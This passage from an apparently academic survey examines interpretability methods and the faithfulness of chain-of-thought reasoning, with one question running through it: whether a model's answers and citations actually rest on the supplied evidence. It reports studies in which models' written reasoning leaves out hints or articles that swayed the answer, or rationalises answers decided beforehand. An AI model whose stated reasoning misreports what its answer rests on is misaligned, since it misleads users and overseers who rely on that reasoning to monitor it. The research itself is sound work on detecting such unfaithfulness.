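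### Patches that use dormant pathways

A patch can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and co-authors identified this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It affects methods that swap only part of a state, such as its component along one direction.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 if the passage names Bonn as the capital and 1 if it names Berlin, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, though a positive value would make the model say "Berlin". Copying the whole state from a Berlin run into a Bonn run changes the Bonn run's state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The answer stays the same because the second number is still 0.

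Now suppose the researcher swaps only the part along the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two numbers. The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its part along that direction is (1, 1). Adding this to the Bonn state gives

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the model outputs "Berlin". The direction appears to carry the name of the capital from the passage to the answer. But the patch has activated a normally dormant pathway with information that the model doesn't use.

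Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors disputed this interpretation in a reply. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and co-authors' definition, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how the researchers trained and evaluated their patches.

Tanyel and Ayvaz later looked at a broader sign of trouble. When a method learns which part of a state to swap, swapping that part often moves the output further than swapping the entire state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output the other way. In the example with two numbers, swapping the other part, along (1, −1), would set the second number to −1, and the two parts cancel when swapped together.

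Swapping a model's internal state along one direction can change its answer more than replacing the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of this excess to how researchers choose the direction. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the desired answer, and the usual training keeps rewarding larger effects. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along one such direction just before the output moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

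The size of a direction's effect is not evidence that the direction carries real information. A direction with an excessive effect may still carry some, because one part of a state can oppose another. Patching the whole state at the same place is a useful comparison because it involves no training and transfers only values that the model computed itself. The two-number example would fail this comparison.

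### Several explanations for the same results

Competing hypotheses may all pass even strict causal tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched for explanations of small trained networks and found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, with several valid interpretations of each circuit. It also found that the same algorithm could match different parts of a network.

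Different steps can produce the same answers. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then output 1 if either is true. Because the outputs are identical, only tests of the intermediate steps could distinguish the two algorithms. In these experiments, such tests often left more than one possible algorithm.

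An interchange intervention needs a map between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used untrained language models with random weights, which couldn't work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Flexible maps still achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on these models, evidently because the maps themselves supplied the algorithm.

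One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and combine activations but can't perform elaborate calculations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained on simpler tasks do have them. This supports using linear maps as a working assumption, but not as a general rule. Tanyel and Ayvaz also quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map may have learned part of the task.

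This objection applies less to the California swap, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't train the features to make the model say "Sacramento". The same is true of the directions for "spider" and "ant", which came from general text. Testing further predictions makes a rival explanation less plausible. In one test, the researchers exchanged "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed as predicted. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, so a route confirmed for capitals may not exist for doses or dates.

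### Whether a complete route would settle the matter

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the ideal as a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. If researchers overcame all the problems above and traced such a chain from passage 1 to "Berlin", they could settle many factual disputes. They could tell whether the passage supplied the name or only prompted the model to recall it, and whether a second source contributed or would have been used only if the first were missing.

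A trace of the route from evidence to answer wouldn't show whether that route is proper or deviant. If a model looks for the largest city when asked for the capital, every component might still work exactly as training shaped it. The route is wrong only because the question asked for the capital. Keil made the same point about human action, where nothing in the physical events alone marks a causal chain as deviant. The tester has to supply a standard, such as requiring the answer to follow what the passage gives as the capital.

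People can also agree about every step a model takes and still disagree about whether its answer is based on the evidence. Suppose a model recalls "Berlin", checks it against passage 1, finds that they agree and writes "Berlin [1]". If the passage had named Bonn, the check would have failed and the model would have written "Bonn". The content of the passage affects the answer through an internal representation, and the same process could work for every country, but the name "Berlin" came from memory.

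On Blake-Turner's view, the basis of a belief includes causes that sustain it as well as those that start it, so the passage could be part of the answer's basis because it kept the answer in place. Someone who thinks a citation should identify where the words came from would say the model had merely confirmed what it remembered. More detail about the circuit wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already agree on how to describe it.

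The standard can still sensibly depend on what the citation is for. A hospital that revises its dosing guidelines needs answers to change when the passages do, and a model that recalls an answer and then checks it against the passages would meet that need. A historian tracing how an error spread between documents needs to know which text supplied the claim, so the same citation would be misleading.

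## Reasoning written between the evidence and the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often discuss the supplied passages. A model asked for the capital of Germany might write "Passage 1 names Berlin as the capital, and passage 2 is about nightlife", then answer "Berlin [1]". Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model used the evidence, and it may also be a causal step between the passage and the answer. Anyone can read and edit it, unlike the model's internal states.

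A tester can check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and, separately, whether that reasoning reports the evidence that influenced the answer. A model may correctly describe the passage it used, even though writing the description had no effect on its answer. It may also work out its answer in the text but leave out the evidence that led to it.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

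Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged them separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gave a direction:

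$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, they predicted the answer from how closely the activations pointed along $w$. Researchers call a simple classifier of this kind a probe. The table gives its AUC, the same measure as AUROC:

| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
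| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

The probe must have tracked the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. The 1.5B model got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked the correct answers could not have predicted the model's answers that well.

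The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The model therefore probably worked out many of those answers as it wrote.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this changed at most 20% of the answers. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of answers to the anachronism questions changed. The reasoning could therefore affect the answer even though the models usually gave the same answer without it. This means that removing reasoning that supports the answer a model would give anyway can't show that the reasoning had no effect.

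To test whether the direction $w$ influenced the answer, they added a multiple of it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding equally large vectors in random perpendicular directions. Some models then generated false claims that fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

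However, pushing the activations often damaged the reasoning more generally. A judge model classified a sample of 200 flipped answers, and 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations at the tokens of the final answer, and this may have partly biased the choice of the last word instead of changing an earlier verdict.

The results were weaker for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, meaning one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. Findings about ordinary chat models may therefore not apply to models that rely more on what they write.

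### Editing a step can change how the model uses it

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Master's project at Brown University, tested the same reasoning model by changing single digits in its working as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. If the second 511 was changed to 611, for example, a model following the altered digit would give 641 as the next sum. On average, the model followed the altered digit 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it copied an altered sum only about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

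One might conclude that the model mostly ignores its own working. Kang and colleagues suspected that the error itself had made it stop relying on that step. They tested this by fixing the model's attention pattern. They recorded patterns from 20 other addition problems and imposed them on runs with an altered digit. For the second addition, the results were:

| Attention pattern | Model followed the altered digit |
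|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from other runs with an altered digit | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

The middle row shows that fixing the attention does not by itself make the model follow the digit. When the model had to attend to its working as usual, the working usually determined the next number. A tester who only edited the text would have greatly underestimated how much the model normally relies on this step.

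Altering the digit's representation in layers 5 to 19 was most likely to change the sum. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model can still detect the error after an earlier change, and that by later layers it has already selected a number.

This resembles self-repair, except that a single wrong digit was enough to trigger it. GPT-4o may have done something similar when it rejected an absurd drug dose. The experiment used an easy task that the model may be able to do without written steps. The pattern was also less clear in most other steps.

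The researchers also let the model continue writing after an altered step and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 13.3%, it carried the error through its working but gave the correct sum. In another 10%, it added an odd step that made the error fit, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In these last two groups, the model evidently had another way to reach the sum.

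### When the answer settles

The answer may also depend on some parts of the reasoning and not others. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

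$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The experiments covered three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Answers tended to arrive abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This shift came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The later reasoning often included doubts and rechecks, but the answer rarely changed.

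Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no influence on the answer. As a further test, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text seems to have some influence too. Altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the model could still read the sound working before the boundary.

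These findings are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues because Scalena and colleagues kept only problems that the models couldn't solve without reasoning. On those problems, the answer depended on at least the first part of the written reasoning.

The point of commitment also depends on how researchers define it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once its forced answers are correct and stay correct. By this stricter standard, models committed on arithmetic problems near the end of their reasoning, even though they could often give the correct answer from the prompt alone. Forcing an answer may make a model choose sooner than it otherwise would. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead defines commitment by the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers before it states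 one.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents choosing which way to move. About half of their reasoning typically came after they had committed to a move, but they settled only 37% of decisions before the text first mentioned a move as a choice.

### An early answer can still come from the evidence

If a model's answer is determined before it writes any reasoning, the answer can still be based on the passages that the reasoning discusses. The passages are in the prompt, so the model has already processed them when it writes its first word. It may take "Berlin" from passage 1 at that stage, then write reasoning that describes this step but plays no part in producing the answer.

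In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested the Eternis-Forecaster models, which answer questions about future events using news articles in the prompt. They made the 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the main test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

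Yet the articles mattered a great deal. An eight-billion-parameter version was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% when they didn't. Some of this gap may arise because events the press has discussed are easier to predict, but a model that ignored the articles would be unlikely to show such a large difference.

Early commitment is therefore evidence about when an answer formed. To find out where it came from, a tester could change "Berlin" to "Bonn" in passage 1 and force an answer before the model writes any reasoning. If the model answers "Bonn", it had already used the passage. Late commitment doesn't prove that a model used the evidence either, because the model may recall facts from training one sentence at a time and settle on an answer only at the end.

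The reasoning and the early answer may also share a source. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found internal features that were common to written reasoning and direct answers and had similar effects on both. The reasoning could then describe the answer's grounds correctly even if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning. Similarly, a citation marker can be a good sign of an answer's source when both come from the same match.

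### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Two studies published in 2025 provide the best-known evidence that a model's written reasoning can misreport what its answer was based on. Yanda Chen and co-authors added hints to benchmark questions and checked whether models that used a hint said so. Models often disclosed the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they used it. Iván Arcuschin and co-authors asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". According to Cox and colleagues, the models were systematically biased towards "yes" or "no" and then wrote reasoning that justified those answers. A model biased towards "yes" might argue that X is bigger than Y in one response and that Y is bigger than X in the other.

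Testers have to be careful about which answers they count, because there is nothing misleading about leaving out a hint that made no difference. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses hints that suggest a wrong answer, on open-ended questions that the model gets right without a hint. The score is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switch to the hint and credit it}}{\text{answers that switch to the hint}}$$

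A low rate shows that the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer, but the answer may still depend on the reasoning. A hint could lead a model to write a bad argument, and the argument could then lead it to the hinted answer. Claude's cosine calculation may be a similar case. The final answer may have depended on the written 0.8, but Claude didn't mention that this number came from the user's suggestion.

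### Removing news articles from a forecast

Hints are artificial, so Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecasting model's reasoning reflected the influence of real evidence. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, making 1,303 removals in total. For each prompt, they averaged the model's stated probability over three forecasts, then measured how far each removal moved this average.

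They measured the change in the reasoning by comparing the words and character sequences of different texts. If $S$ is the average similarity, the change is

$$S(\text{original}, \text{original}) - S(\text{original}, \text{article removed})$$

The first term compares repeated runs of the same prompt, because the wording varies even when the evidence doesn't. A positive result means removing the article changed the text more than rerunning the prompt would.

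The rank correlation between the change in forecast and the change in reasoning was only 0.215, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always rise together. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have in a rerun. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence.

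The 23% is an uncertain estimate of unreported influence, partly because forecasts vary from run to run. With three forecasts per prompt, a run-to-run standard deviation of about 6.6 points would push roughly 35% of comparisons past the five-point threshold even if no article had any effect. This matches the observed share (460 of 1,303). The actual variation may be smaller, but some of the 107 cases could be due to chance.

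Similarity of wording is also an indirect measure of what the reasoning reports. A model could mention an influential article in only one sentence and write much the same text even with the article removed. Removing an article could also change the predicted answer but leave the stated probability at 60%, in which case the article would count as having no influence.

The model's reasoning cited influential evidence much more often when that evidence was fabricated. The researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The article influenced the forecast and was cited in the reasoning on 81.2% of the questions. On 12 questions, it influenced the forecast but the reasoning never mentioned it. The two results needn't conflict, because an invented article that points to a different outcome is probably more noticeable than one of several real articles that each move a forecast slightly.

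Changes in the model's activations tracked changes in the forecast better than the text did. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to estimate from the activations whether a forecast was correct. Across both experiments, changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. In the 107 stealth cases, the estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. The probe could help detect that a forecast has shifted, but it doesn't identify the article responsible.

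### Newer models

Developers usually keep the full reasoning of their leading models private, so most independent tests use smaller open ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews the safety reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful in some situations than that of a previous-generation model. It also describes a large increase in the tasks the model can do without written reasoning. Anthropic's reports show that unfaithful reasoning persists in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. The companies measure faithfulness differently. The review covers three leading developers, and none of them reports a full set of tests.

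Researchers also disagree about why written reasoning helps. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. A 2024 study supports this view, finding that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable reasoning. If Kambhampati is right, an answer may depend on the text being there but not on what it says, which would fail the Content condition. But in Kang and colleagues' experiment, changing one digit often changed the next sum, so the content did matter, at least in that task.

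Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how Qwen 3 32B would respond to altered questions, and seeing its explanations raised their accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Their explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they confidently described which changes would alter the answer and were often wrong. The results may differ because the first study used classification of data in tables and the second used open-ended prompts.

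### A basis at one remove

Suppose passage 1 leads a model to write "Passage 1 names Berlin as the capital", and that sentence leads it to answer "Berlin". Philosophers who think basing is transitive would say the answer is based on the passage. Ye gives the example of someone who infers "*p* and *q*" from "*p* and *q* and *r*", and then infers *p*. This person's belief in *p* seems to rest on the original three-part belief. Swain's theory, which counts the early steps in a chain of reasoning, gives the same result. On McCain's account, which counts only direct causes, the answer would be based on the written sentence but not on the passage.

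A passage may affect a language model's answer both directly and through the written reasoning, because it remains in the prompt while the model writes the answer. A tester could look for a direct effect by combining a passage that names Bonn with reasoning that names Berlin. If the model answers "Bonn", the passage influenced the answer directly. If it answers "Berlin", the reasoning may have outweighed the passage, or the model may have answered from memory. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the model may also detect the mismatch and stop using the texts as it normally would, which would complicate the test.

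The dispute also affects cases where a model's written reasoning misstates the basis of its answer. Suppose a user suggests Berlin, which leads the model to build an argument for Berlin from passage 1, and that argument leads it to answer "Berlin". Swain's definition would include the suggestion in the basis of the answer. McCain would say that the answer is based on the argument, even though the argument came from the suggestion. For Ye, the suggestion is part of the basis only if the model represents it as supporting the answer and this representation explains the suggestion's influence. On all three views, the citation misleads the reader if the model would have used the same passage to argue for Munich had the user suggested Munich.
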